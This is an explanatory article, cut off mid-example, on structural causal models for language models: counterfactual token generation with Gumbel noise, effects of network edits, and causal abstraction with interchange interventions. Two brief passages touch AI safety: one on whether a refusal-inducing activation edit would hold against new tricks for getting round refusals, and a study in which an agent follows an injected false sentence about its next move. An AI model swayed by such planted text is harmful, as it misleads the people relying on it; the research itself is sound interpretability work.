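# Causal models of language model outputs and how they generalise

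## What a structural causal model is and where one can be drawn around a language model

A structural causal model describes a system mathematically, with the value of each variable determined by its direct causes and a random term that stands for everything the model leaves out. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the framework from the 1990s onwards. Researchers in medicine, economics and computer science use it to work out what would happen if someone changed one part of a system, which they usually cannot learn from statistics on the unchanged system alone.

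People ask such questions about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They ask why a model wrote one sentence and not another, or whether a model that behaved well on everything its developers tried will also behave well on material unlike its training data. The second question is about generalisation, which *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) defines roughly as the ability to transfer what a system has learned from past experience to new experience. To answer these questions, researchers have drawn causal models around the language model's choice of words, its internal computation, the world its training text describes, and its training process, and an answer from one of these causal models may not hold in another.

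### Variables, noise and a storm

Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, give each variable Xᵢ an assignment of the form

Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

where PAᵢ stands for the direct causes of Xᵢ, fᵢ is a fixed function and Uᵢ is the noise term. The sign := means "compute the left side from the right side", as in a computer program, and it does not run backwards. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) in fact describes the whole model as a program that starts from random seeds and produces data line by line. No variable may be among its own causes, and in the simplest version the noise terms are independent of one another. If two of them moved together, some unrecorded thing would be causing both, and it would belong in the model.

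In a hypothetical town with a newspaper and an airport, W is 1 on days with a storm, H is 1 when the paper runs a storm headline, and C is 1 when a report of cancelled flights appears.

- W := U_W, where U_W is 1 with probability 0.3
- H := W, flipped if U_H = 1, which has probability 0.1
- C := W, flipped if U_C = 1, which has probability 0.1

So the headline and the report each copy the weather, with a 10% chance of error, and neither has any influence on the other.

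Suppose a visitor sees the headline and wonders whether flights are cancelled. The share of days with the headline is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34, and the share with both the headline and the report is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.25. Hence P(C=1 | H=1) = 0.25 / 0.34, or about 0.74, so the headline is good evidence of cancelled flights.

Suppose someone bribes the editor to run the headline whatever the weather. This is an intervention, which sets a variable to a value from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. To calculate the effect of this intervention, written do(H=1), we replace the line for H with H := 1. The lines for W and C stay the same, so P(C=1 | do(H=1)) = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34, which is how often the report appears without the intervention. The gap between 0.74 and 0.34 comes from the storm. The storm is a confounder, a common cause of two variables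 that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other.

To get 0.34 without intervening, a statistician needs weather records. They can then take the share of reports on stormy days with a headline (0.9) and on calm days with a headline (0.1), and weight the two by how common stormy and calm days are in general (0.3 and 0.7). The visitor's 0.74 comes from the same two shares, but gives more weight to the stormy one because 79% of headline days are stormy.

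A counterfactual is narrower because it concerns what would have happened in one particular case, with the same noise, if a variable had been different. Suppose the headline and the report both appeared last Tuesday. The counterfactual question is whether the report would have appeared if the paper had not run the headline. Calculating the answer takes three steps.

1. Infer the noise. Two histories fit Tuesday: a storm with no errors (probability 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.243) and a calm day with two errors (0.7 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.007). Scaled to add up to one, they have probabilities 0.972 and 0.028.
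2. Change the variable. Replace the line for H with H := 0.
3. Recompute, keeping the noise from step 1. After a storm with no error the report appears. On a calm day with an error in the report, it appears as well.

The answer is yes, with certainty. Tuesday's report owed nothing to the headline, whichever history is the true one.

### The three rungs

Pearl ranks causal questions on three rungs: association (seeing), intervention (doing) and counterfactual (imagining). The probability of a report of cancelled flights when there is no storm headline is different on each rung. Among days when the paper runs no storm headline, the report appears on 14%. If the town banned the headline, the report would appear on 34% of days. Last Tuesday, the report would certainly still have appeared without the headline. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) describes one procedure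 for all three rungs. The full procedure gives a counterfactual, omitting the step that infers the noise gives the effect of an intervention, and omitting the step that changes a variable gives an association.

A treatment can be associated with higher survival on the first rung and still reduce survival on the second. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, construct a population in which 74% of patients who take a drug survive, against 32% of those who do not. Yet 25% would survive if doctors gave the drug to everyone and 40% would if they gave it to no one, so the drug harms patients on average. Patients who take it survive more often because doctors prescribe it to those with a certain symptom, which only people with a natural resistance to the disease develop. On the third rung, the drug would have saved about 2% of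 the untreated patients who died.

Information from a higher rung of this ranking can answer questions on the lower rungs, but the reverse is not true in general. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a short note by Pearl, explains that nobody can rerun an experiment on people who have already taken a drug to see how they would have fared without it. Bareinboim and colleagues prove a general version: if a structural causal model is drawn at random from any smooth distribution over such models, the probability that evidence from a lower rung alone would settle every question on a higher one is zero. Adding assumptions to the evidence can make some higher-rung questions answerable, as in the small example of the correction with weather records.

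The storm town example shows that even perfect experiments may not be enough to answer a counterfactual question. In the model above, an error flips the report. In an alternative model, the reporting office tosses two biased coins every morning. If the day is stormy, it uses the first coin, which yields a report nine times in ten. If the day is calm, it uses the second, which yields a report one time in ten. Both models predict the same frequencies for every observation and experiment. But they differ on whether a report that appeared by mistake on a calm day would also have appeared had there been a storm. Under the flipping rule it would not, because the same error would have suppressed a true report. With the two coins, it would have appeared with probability 0.9.

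A quantity is identifiable when the available evidence and the stated assumptions determine it, up to named differences that do not matter. That last counterfactual is not identifiable from experiments. The effect of the headline is not identifiable from headlines and flight reports alone, because three explanations fit the same records: headlines cause cancellations, cancellations cause headlines, or something else causes both. Telling them apart requires a different kind of evidence or a defensible assumption, not more data of the same kind. Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate the problem with stork numbers, which predict human birth rates across Europe. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that claims about the insides of language models should meet the same standard, and that each should state which rival explanations the evidence has not ruled out.

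### What a language model does

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary from the tokens so far. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If "The storm closed the" had only three possible continuations, with scores of 2 for "airport", 1 for "school" and −3 for "piano", their probabilities would be about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005. The program then samples a token, which means drawing one at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again, until it draws a token that marks the end.

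A neural network computes the scores from the tokens. It is a stack of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers, called activations, from the list below it. Each layer's computation depends on its weights, which are set by training. During training, an algorithm goes through an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights a little at a time to raise the probability of the token that really comes next. This procedure is defined without reference to storms, newspapers or causes.

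### Four places to draw the model

The most literal place to draw a structural causal model is around the sampling of tokens. Each token is a variable, its causes are the tokens before it and the network's weights, and the noise is the randomness the program uses to draw it. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, describe text generation this way, so that fixing the noise determines the whole text. They have to specify how the random draw works, and they choose a method known as Gumbel noise, because different methods can give the same probabilities but different counterfactuals, as the two coins illustrated. An intervention here means swapping a word in the prompt or editing the network. The question about generalisation is whether an intervention has the same effect on other prompts as on the ones tested.

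The variables can be whole sentences instead of single tokens. In *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators*, Bynum and Cho (2024) draw the arrows between sentences by hand and have a language model write each sentence from only the sentences that cause it. In one demonstration with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the weather influences both whether a runner goes to the gym and how her marathon time changes. In another, the arrows are reversed, so the gym and the marathon time influence the weather. GPT-2 produced data that fitted each graph, so the arrows in such a model are not evidence of what the network has learned about weather.

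A second causal model can be drawn inside the network, with activations as the variables and layers as the functions. This model has no noise, because the same input always gives the same activations. An experimenter can also rerun the identical case with one number changed, which a doctor cannot do. But there are far too many numbers to read, and none has a name. Researchers therefore propose a high-level model, a small causal model that people can read, as a description of what the network computes on some task. The theory of when such a description is correct is called causal abstraction, after work such as *Causal Abstraction* (2023). The question of generalisation is then whether a description that fits the network on the tested inputs also fits it on others. Joshi and colleagues use refusal as an example. If overwriting some activations makes a chatbot refuse harmful requests, that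 establishes an effect on the tested prompts, but leaves open whether the same edit would work against a new trick for getting round the refusal.

The causal model can also describe the world that produced the text. In this case W is the storm, and the newspaper archive contains H and C but no record of W. That makes W a latent variable, one that helped to produce the data but never appears in it. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, study a miniature world where every latent variable is known. A robot moves about an 8-by-8 grid, and each training text gives the starting grid, the final grid and the six to ten instructions that connect them, but none of the grids in between. Knowing where the robot stands before its last instruction helps to predict that instruction, so training on prediction alone might lead a network to represent the hidden grids. Identifiability is again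 a problem, since the texts may fit several worlds. Jin and Rinard point out that a single text would fit equally well if "put marker" meant "jump to a random location" and the next instruction brought the robot back. For generalisation, it matters whether the network has learned the hidden causes or only the correlations they leave in the text, because those correlations may change if the town changes.

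The last place to draw a causal model is around the training run. Hupkes and colleagues write a network's weights as the outcome of a random process that depends on the training data, the training settings and the initial weights. Intervening in this model takes a lot of compute, because it means changing the data, training again and comparing the results. Jin and Rinard extend their own causal model to cover training, but remark that retraining would take too much compute for large networks. Where retraining is feasible, it can help investigate which feature of the training data made the network behave as it does on unfamiliar input, a question that the finished network alone cannot settle. The training run also matters for causal models drawn in the other places. Bynum and Cho note that everything a language model writes has the training data as a common ancestor, so two of its answers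 may agree even if neither influenced the other.

It is easy to confuse these causal models because the same words describe an intervention in each. A language model that had learned the town's archive perfectly would give the flight report a probability of 0.74 if its prompt included the storm headline, and 0.14 if the prompt covered a day without it. In the causal model of token sampling, editing the prompt to include the headline has an effect of 0.60 on the report's probability, while in the causal model of the town, the headline has no effect on the flights. Both statements are true, and the language model has made no mistake, since it was predicting text and the headline is evidence about what text comes next.

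### Three ways of going beyond the training data

"Unlike the training data" covers at least three situations, and they make different demands.

The mildest change is new wording of a familiar task. The headline reads "Gale batters coast" instead of "Storm hits town", and the right conclusion is the same. Models can fail even here if they have learned to rely on an accidental feature of the phrasing. Hupkes and colleagues describe systems that were meant to judge whether one sentence contradicts another but could answer after reading only the second, partly because the people who wrote the test items tended to use words like "not" in contradictions. Such systems do worse when someone phrases the items differently.

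An input can also combine familiar parts in a new way. For example, a network trained on text about storms that close airports and strikes that close ports might be given a text about a strike at an airport. Statisticians would class both this and new wording as covariate shift, because the inputs have changed but the rule that links them to correct answers has not. For causal purposes it seems worth separating the two, because new wording requires the network to ignore something irrelevant, while a new combination requires it to represent the parts in a form it can recombine. Saying that a network can handle new combinations is therefore a claim about how its computation is organised.

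In the remaining case, the causes themselves have changed. Suppose the climate turns mild and the probability of a storm falls from 0.3 to 0.05. The newspaper and the airport behave as before, but the chance of a flight report after a headline drops from 0.74 to 0.36, because most headlines are now errors. If instead the weather stays the same and a new editor runs the storm headline every day, the chance drops to 0.34. In both towns, storms still produce flight reports nine times in ten, so someone who looks out of the window can still rely on that rule. If the airport installs better landing equipment, that rule fails too, though the rule about headlines would survive.

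These are all distribution shifts, differences between the conditions a model was trained or tested under and those it is now used in. Schölkopf and colleagues trace every such shift to a change in at least one causal mechanism, and hypothesize that small shifts usually change only a few. They use the example of altitude and temperature at weather stations. Austria and Switzerland have different mixes of high and low stations, but altitude affects temperature in nearly the same way in both, so a rule learned in Austria that predicts temperature from altitude should also work in Switzerland. A rule that predicts altitude from temperature also depends on Austria's mix of stations. If the hypothesis is right, a system that represents each mechanism separately has little to relearn after a small shift, whereas many of the correlations in a system that stores only correlations may become wrong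 at once.

Outsiders often do not know what was in a large language model's training data, so they cannot tell which of these situations a test presents. Hupkes and colleagues reviewed 449 papers on generalisation and found many studies that assumed the training and test material differed without checking, in some cases because the developers had not released the training text. A good score on such a test could reflect any of the three abilities, or the network may have seen the answers before.

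## The view that text generation is itself a causal model

The equations in a causal model of token sampling are known, because the network that computes the scores and the sampler that draws a token are both programs that an experimenter can run again. In a causal model of a town or a hospital, the equations would have to be guessed. Two research groups used this in 2024 to work out what a language model would have written if something had been different. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, changed words in the text, while Ravfogel and colleagues changed the network.

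Changing a word and running the program again does not isolate the effect of the change, because the sampler also draws new random numbers. In an example from Chatzi and colleagues, a chatbot says its favourite colour is blue and adds that this is the colour of the sea. If someone changes "blue" to "purple" and lets the program continue, the next sentence may thank the user for asking. The new colour could have caused this, but the sentence might have changed even if the colour had stayed blue. A counterfactual keeps this random noise the same, so it needs a description of the sampler in which the noise is a separate input.

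### Keeping the noise the same

Both groups describe the sampler with the same rule. At step t, the next token is the token w with the largest total

s_t(w) + U_t(w)

where s_t(w) is the network's score for w after the text so far, and U_t(w) is a random number. Every token in the vocabulary gets its own independent random number at every step. These numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, which a programmer can produce by drawing R evenly between 0 and 1 and computing −log(−log R). With this distribution, each token wins with exactly its softmax probability, so the rule changes nothing about how often the model writes what. But all the randomness now sits in U.

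Chatzi and colleagues run the sampler themselves and save the state of the random number generator at each step, so that they can recreate the noise later. Ravfogel and colleagues start from a text that already exists, whose noise nobody recorded, and infer what the noise could have been. At each position in the text, they

1. draw a total for the token that appears there, from the distribution of winning totals;
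2. draw a total for every other token, from its own distribution cut off at the winner's total;
3. subtract each token's score from its total, which leaves its noise.

They then run the changed network with this noise, and use fresh noise for any positions beyond the end of the original text. Many noise values could have produced the same text, so this method gives a probability distribution over counterfactual texts, whereas using recorded noise gives exactly one text.

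### An example with three tokens

Suppose a network gives the tokens a, b and c probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and changing the prompt makes them 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The logarithms of the probabilities can serve as scores, because adding the same constant to every score does not change which total is largest. Halving the probability of a lowers its total by log 2, or about 0.69, and doubling the probability of b raises its total by the same amount. The total for c does not change.

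If the sampler originally drew b, b had the largest total. That total has gone up and no other total has, so the counterfactual token must be b.

If the sampler originally drew a, it still draws a after the change only if a led b by more than 1.39 (a loses 0.69 and b gains 0.69) and led c by more than 0.69. To find how often that happens, we can give b and c those amounts as head starts in the original draw. A head start of 1.39 is equivalent to multiplying a token's probability by 4, and one of 0.69 to multiplying it by 2, so a still wins with probability 0.6 / (0.6 + 1.2 + 0.2) = 0.3. Without the head starts, a wins with probability 0.6, so the sampler still draws a in half of the cases where it originally did. A similar calculation divides the other half into 0.46 for b and 0.04 for c.

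Fresh sampling from the new probabilities would give 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 whatever the first token had been. The counterfactual favours the token that really appeared, and we can derive exactly how far. Call the observed token o and a rival r, and write p for the old probabilities and q for the new ones. Because o won,

log p(o) + U(o) ≥ log p(r) + U(r).

For r to win in the counterfactual,

log q(r) + U(r) > log q(o) + U(o).

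Adding the two lines cancels the noise and leaves q(r)/p(r) > q(o)/p(o). So a rival can replace the observed token only if the rival's probability has grown by a larger factor, or shrunk by a smaller one, than the observed token's. This property is called counterfactual stability. In the example, the probability of c stays the same while that of a halves, so c can replace a.

In a longer text, replacing one token changes the scores for everything after it. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model from Meta, write a story about a Captain Lyra who finds a treasure island and loses everything she cares about. They renamed her Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. With fresh noise, the new story diverged after a few words. With the original noise, it followed the old one through two more sentences, up to the sighting of the island, then diverged and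 ended with Maeve reunited with a lost love. The new name alone had changed the scores enough to alter a word, which then affected the words after it.

They also tested this on 2,000 questions from real chatbot conversations, using two Llama-sized models and making two single-token changes per answer. On average, the regenerated text was closer to the original when they kept the noise. Chatbots often sample only from the few most likely tokens, which removes the guarantee of stability. Keeping the noise still brought the texts closer together in that setting.

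### What the probabilities leave open

The Gumbel rule is one of many sampling rules that produce the right probabilities. A simpler one lays the tokens end to end on a line of length 1, gives each a stretch as long as its probability, and picks the token whose stretch contains a randomly drawn point. Fixing the noise means keeping that point in place while the stretches change length, so the counterfactual depends on the order in which the programmer laid out the tokens.

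The table shows the counterfactual probabilities of a, b and c, in that order, for the example above.

| Observed token | Gumbel noise | One point, order a, b, c | One point, order a, c, b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50, 0.46, 0.04 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.50, 0.33, 0.17 |
| b | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| c | 0, 0.23, 0.77 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |

If the sampler drew c, that token would certainly have stayed c after the change under one ordering and certainly have become b under the other. But all three samplers give the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 before the change and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 after it. As with the two coins, no record of the outputs, however long, could distinguish them.

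Ravfogel and colleagues chose Gumbel noise because it satisfies stability and because it is the only option under a model of choice that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927. In that model, a person adds random noise to the value of each option and picks the one with the largest total. If a sampler works this way, with more than two tokens to choose from and independent noise from the same distribution for each, only Gumbel noise gives softmax probabilities. But a language model's sampler doesn't have to work this way, and Ravfogel and colleagues describe the assumption as mainly an appeal to precedent. Other samplers are also stable and give different counterfactuals. Chatzi and colleagues acknowledge an argument by Martin Haugh and Raghav Singal that stability suits only some applications and can allow counterfactuals it was meant to exclude.

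How much this matters seems to depend on the purpose. If a company runs its chatbot with a Gumbel sampler and saves the noise, then what the chatbot would have written under other conditions is a fact about that program, and anyone with the files can check it. For a text of unknown origin, the same calculation requires an assumption about the sampler. In both cases the answer depends on the sampler as well as the network, so the same network with a different sampler would have a different counterfactual.

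### Side effects of editing a network

Developers sometimes edit a trained network to correct a fact or change its style, and want the edit to change nothing else. Comparing newly sampled texts from before and after the edit is a poor way to check this, because two samples from an unedited network also differ. If the sampling noise is held fixed, an unedited network reproduces its text word for word, so any difference between the texts from before and after the edit comes from the edit.

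Ravfogel and colleagues used this to test several kinds of edit on GPT2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2, and on the base version of Llama 3 8B. They used MEMIT, which changes a single fact by rewriting a small part of the weights, to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome and koalas from Australia to New Zealand. They also steered the activations towards truthfulness or from male towards female biographies, and compared Llama 3 with the version that Meta had trained to follow instructions. For each edit, they had the original model continue the first five words of 500 random Wikipedia sentences by up to 25 tokens, then generated the counterfactual continuations. Hardly any of these sentences concerned museums or koalas, so a perfectly targeted fact edit would have left almost all the continuations unchanged.

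The MEMIT edits came closest to this, with 10–15% of the original text having to change to produce the counterfactual text. The other methods changed more. Given the opening "It was also included on", for instance, Llama 3 continued with a limited-edition vinyl single and its instruction-trained version with a live album, and neither is wrong. These percentages do not measure damage, because one harmless substitution early in a sentence can change the rest of it. But they show that editing even one fact affects text about something else.

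A further test used 75 sentences from GPT2-XL that placed the Louvre in Paris. After the edit, 54.6% of the counterfactuals placed it in Rome and 45.4% still had it in Paris. The second figure overstates how often the edit fails, because the test used only sentences in which the sampler had drawn "Paris". The inferred noise therefore favours "Paris", and stability keeps that word unless the edit moved the probabilities far enough. Fresh samples from the edited network should mention Rome more often. The edit also changed other details. In one sentence, the founding of the Louvre moved from 1308 to 1108 and its founder became a pope. The counterfactual text does not show whether such changes are unintended side effects or reasonable consequences of the move to Rome, where a medieval museum might well have had a pope behind it.

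### When the same word means something else

Stability favours the observed token whatever that token means. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) object that this gives the wrong results for agents, language models that act on their surroundings by writing out actions. Suppose an agent in a text adventure meets a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide. We want to know what it would have done if it had met a lion instead, where option 2 is to confront the lion. Keeping the noise raises the probability of the token "2", so the agent becomes more likely to confront the lion because it hid from the bear.

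Their remedy is to reason about a summary of the action, such as whether it was cautious, instead of the token. The method first infers the noise behind the observed summary, then uses it to find how likely each value of the summary would be in the new situation. Finally, it reweights the model's own action probabilities to match those likelihoods and chooses an action from the result. Suppose the second step makes caution 90% likely in the jungle, and the model's own probabilities for options 1, 2 and 3 are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Options 1 and 3 are the cautious ones, so they share the 90% in proportion and get 0.54 and 0.36, while option 2, confronting the lion, gets 0.10. Pona and colleagues prove that averaging these counterfactuals over the noise gives back the model's ordinary probabilities in the new situation, as it should.

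They tested the method on 250 short biographies by GPT2-XL, using the same kind of gender steering as Ravfogel and colleagues. The most likely profession changed in 4% of cases, compared with 40% for the token-level method. In a second test, they replaced one word at the end of a Reddit comment, and the most likely emotion in GPT2-XL's continuation changed in 2% of cases, compared with 32%. These results are less impressive than they look because the method is built to preserve the profession or the emotion. When another language model chose the summary, the rates for GPT2-XL rose to 12% and 27%, still well below those of the token-level method.

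The two methods also suit different purposes. A developer who wants to know whether gender steering turns surgeons into nurses needs the token-level counterfactual, since the abstract one holds the profession steady and would hide the effect. Someone using the agent as a stand-in for a person in a simulation may care only about what a cautious character would do. The abstract method is better for that purpose, but someone has to decide beforehand that caution should carry over. It also no longer describes the program that produced the text, because it overrides how that program draws tokens.

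### Changing the text and reading off the effect

Many questions about a language model do not need a counterfactual. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 invent census records, then changed each person's sex while keeping the sampling noise fixed. Among the 114 people with an income, men and women had the same median. Most of the men would have had the same income or less if the record had said "female", and most of the women would have had the same or more if it had said "male". Keeping the noise fixed shows how the change affects each invented person. The average effect is a question for the second rung, and enough fresh samples would also answer it.

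In a causal model of text, the arrows follow the order of the words. Each census record listed income before education, so in this model a person's income could affect their schooling, but not the reverse.

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) measured how strongly earlier words affect an agent's next action. The agent was gpt-oss-20b, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, which had to find its way through a 9-by-9 grid with walls, a key and a locked door. It wrote out its reasoning before each move. The researchers interrupted this reasoning at 240 points and added a sentence saying that, on a second look at the grid, the correct move was the one the model currently ranked second. They then made the model choose a move immediately and recorded the most probable one, which avoided sampling noise.

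In 201 cases, the suggested move differed from the one the model had gone on to make in the original run. Among these, the added sentence always switched the choice when the original move had a probability below 0.7 at the time of the interruption, and it still did so in 62.5% of cases when that probability was at least 0.95. A similar sentence that named no move changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases. The grid remained in the prompt throughout, so the model could in principle have checked the suggestion and rejected it.

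The sentence clearly caused the switch, but it is less clear how. The network may have treated it as evidence about the grid, or it may have repeated the last move mentioned in the text. The neutral sentence doesn't help distinguish these possibilities because it contained no move to repeat. Another experiment makes repetition less likely to be the full explanation. Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt for one decision with the start of the reasoning from another, and the model's choice followed the transplanted reasoning. On average, it gave the move that belonged to that reasoning a probability of at least 0.60, compared with at most 0.17 for the move that belonged to the prompt. This held even when they transplanted only the first tenth of the reasoning, although the reasoning typically did not mention a candidate move until nearly a third of the way through. Edits to the activations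 just before the choice had much weaker effects.

All of these results come from forcing the model to choose partway through its reasoning, on one grid layout. The model might have corrected the error if it had been allowed to continue.

### Arrows drawn by hand

In Bynum and Cho's sequence-driven structural causal models, a person draws the causal arrows between sentence variables and lists the sentences each variable can take, such as "The weather outside is rainy" and four alternatives. The program prompts the language model with the variable's direct causes, has it score each listed sentence, rescales the scores to sum to one, and samples a sentence using them as probabilities.

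An intervention replaces one of the sentences. To produce a counterfactual, the program keeps the background sentences and everything else that the intervention cannot affect, and redraws the rest with new random numbers. This is not quite a counterfactual by the definition used for the storm town, because some of the noise changes. Bynum and Cho largely avoid the problem by treating the probability of the final sentence as the outcome, rather than the sentence the program draws.

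They mainly use this to test statistical methods that estimate causal effects, because the true effect is known for every case, which is never true of real patients. They built a causal model with 14 variables about a woman with breast cancer, ending with the level of a protein called PD-L1 in her tumour and the choice of treatment. In one of the resulting datasets, a simple comparison of patients with high and low PD-L1 suggested that the protein lowered the outcome, when its true effect was to raise it.

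Researchers can also use the same data to examine the language model. In the data generated with GPT-2, a higher level of PD-L1 made no difference on average to the choice of one drug combination, while in the data from Llama 3 8B it always made that choice more likely. A doctor could ask which is closer to medical practice. But the answer depends on the graph, which the researchers supplied. Language models can also be sensitive to small changes in phrasing, so Bynum and Cho wrote ten versions of every sentence. An effect that persists across phrasings is evidence only of how the network responds to prompts like these, in which every sentence comes from a fixed list.

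### What this says about unfamiliar inputs

A network produces scores for any string of tokens, so these counterfactuals are as well defined on unfamiliar inputs as on familiar ones. An engineer investigating a failure can therefore keep the sampling noise fixed, replace one unusual feature of the prompt with an ordinary one, and see whether the failure disappears.

Predicting the next failure is harder. When Chatzi and colleagues deleted the word "trusty" from the description of Captain Lyra's ship, the story stayed the same until its last few words. When they changed the ship's name, a rival captain appeared and defeated her. They could not have predicted from the causal model which edit would matter more. The model represents the whole network as a single function from text to scores, and the only way to learn what that function does with a new text is to run it.

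A language model's counterfactuals can be correct about the program but wrong about the town it learned from. Suppose a model has learned the storm town's archive perfectly and writes a text with both the storm headline and the report of cancelled flights. Removing the headline lowers the report's probability from 0.74 to 0.14, so with the same noise the report would still have appeared with probability 0.14 / 0.74, or about 0.19. In the town itself, it would certainly have appeared. After the climate turned mild, the model would continue to give the report a probability of 0.74 after a storm headline, when the correct value is 0.36. Its counterfactuals would also be unchanged, so they would not help in the new climate.

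The model might be able to adapt, for example if its prompt mentioned the milder weather, but this depends on whether it has learned only the correlation or represents the storm internally. Its scores on the archive would be the same in both cases, as would the causal model of its token sampling.

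## The view that a network carries out a simpler causal model

What a language model computes between the input text and the output scores determines whether it represents the storm or only the correlations that storms produce in the archive. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to find out by experiment.

The researcher guesses a high-level model that solves the same task as the network, looks for parts of the network that might represent the model's variables, then intervenes on both the model and the network and compares the results. If the results always match, the high-level model correctly predicts the effect of every intervention that it can express.

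### Matching interventions

Suppose a network adds three numbers x, y and z. It might first compute S = x + y, store S at some location L among its activations, and then add z. To test this, we run the network on (4, 5, 6) and save the activations at L. We then run it on (1, 2, 3), but replace the activations at L with the saved ones. The same change in the high-level model sets S to 4 + 5 = 9, so the answer becomes 9 + 3 = 12. If the network also outputs 12, the two match. It would output 6 if it did not use L, and 15 if L held the complete sum.

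This is an interchange intervention: running a network on one input (the base) while replacing part of its activations with those from another (the source). The alignment map is the function that says which part of the activations stands for which variable, in this case L for S. Write N(x; i) for the state of the network when it runs on input x under intervention i, H for the high-level model and τ for the alignment map. H is a causal abstraction of N if

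τ(N(x; i)) = H(τ(x); τ(i))

for every input x and every intervention i that τ can translate. In words, we can intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate first and intervene on the high-level model, and we end up in the same place. Trained networks rarely achieve this perfectly, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output the high-level model predicts.

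An older method, probing, trains a small classifier to predict a quantity such as S from the activations. Geiger, Lu and colleagues built a network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output. An interchange intervention avoids this problem because replacing activations that the network doesn't use leaves its output unchanged.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) apply the same definition to brains and other physical systems. They argue that explaining behaviour by an algorithm means making claims about what would have happened if an intermediate step had come out differently. On their account, a system carries out an algorithm if the algorithm passes the test as a high-level model of that system. Such a model correctly predicts the effect of every change that its variables can express, and an experimenter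 can use it to work out what to change to get a particular result.

### Variables spread over many neurons

In the addition example, S had a location of its own. Real networks often spread a variable over many neurons and use each neuron for several variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that answers yes when two inputs p and q are both 1. It has two neurons:

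- first neuron = 0.94p − 0.34q
- second neuron = 0.34p + 0.94q

It outputs yes if they add up to more than 1.8. This gives the right answer for all four inputs, since the sum is 1.88 when p and q are both 1 and at most 1.28 otherwise.

Suppose we guess that the first neuron stands for p and the second for q. We take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and copy the value of p from the source into the base. The high-level model then has p = 1 and q = 1, so it predicts yes. In the network, the first neuron changes from −0.34 to 0.60 and the second stays at 0.94. Their sum is 1.54, so the network's answer is no.

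This is the only failure among the 16 possible pairs of base and source, so the accuracy for p is 94%, even though neither neuron stands for a single input. However, the predicted answer is often the same whether or not p changes, so a swap that changed nothing would still match in 12 of the 16 pairs, or 75%. Interchange intervention accuracy therefore needs to be compared with a baseline, and here the comparison makes 94% less impressive than it sounds.

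The correct alignment map uses a direction instead of a neuron. The quantity 0.94 × (first neuron) + 0.34 × (second neuron) equals p for every input. Swapping only this quantity changes the base activations from (−0.34, 0.94) to (0.60, 1.28). These add up to 1.88, and the network outputs yes. With this map, all 16 pairs match.

Distributed alignment search is a method for finding such directions in large networks. Let h_base and h_source be the lists of activations at one place in the network for the two inputs. Let Q be a matrix whose k rows are directions of length 1 at right angles to one another. The swap is

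h_new = h_base + QᵀQ(h_source − h_base)

where QᵀQ picks out the part of a list that lies along the k directions. Everything else stays as it was in the base run. The search begins with a random Q and improves it by gradient descent, the algorithm that also trains networks, so as to reduce the loss

−(1/n) Σ log pⱼ(yⱼ)

Here yⱼ is the answer the high-level model gives after the j-th of n interchange interventions, and pⱼ(yⱼ) is the probability the network assigns to that answer after the swap. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout. Researchers now use the method on many questions. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses it with a single direction to study grammar in several languages, and *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) uses it to study comparisons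 of quantities with units.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues first tried distributed alignment search on a small network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. The high-level model has one variable for whether the first pair matches and one for whether the second does. A search over groups of neurons reached 60% accuracy, while distributed alignment search reached 100%.

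They also reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy with BERT, an older language model, on judging whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, as with "taxi" and "car". The variable was whether the first word implies the second. But the subspace they had found divided almost perfectly into one part for each word, so the network was storing the two words there and had not yet computed their relation. The score was high because swapping both words also swaps their relation. The measure compares only final outputs, as *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) stresses, so finding this took a second search inside the subspace.

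### The price-range task

In one standard test of causal abstraction, a language model has to say whether a price lies between two bounds. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, gave this test to Alpaca, a chatbot with 7 billion weights, which answered correctly 85% of the time. One of their high-level models has two variables, L and U. L is 1 if the price is above the lower bound, U is 1 if it is below the upper bound, and the answer is yes if both are 1.

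1. The base prompt has a range of 2.00 to 6.00 dollars and a price of 7.50. So L = 1, U = 0, and the answer is no.
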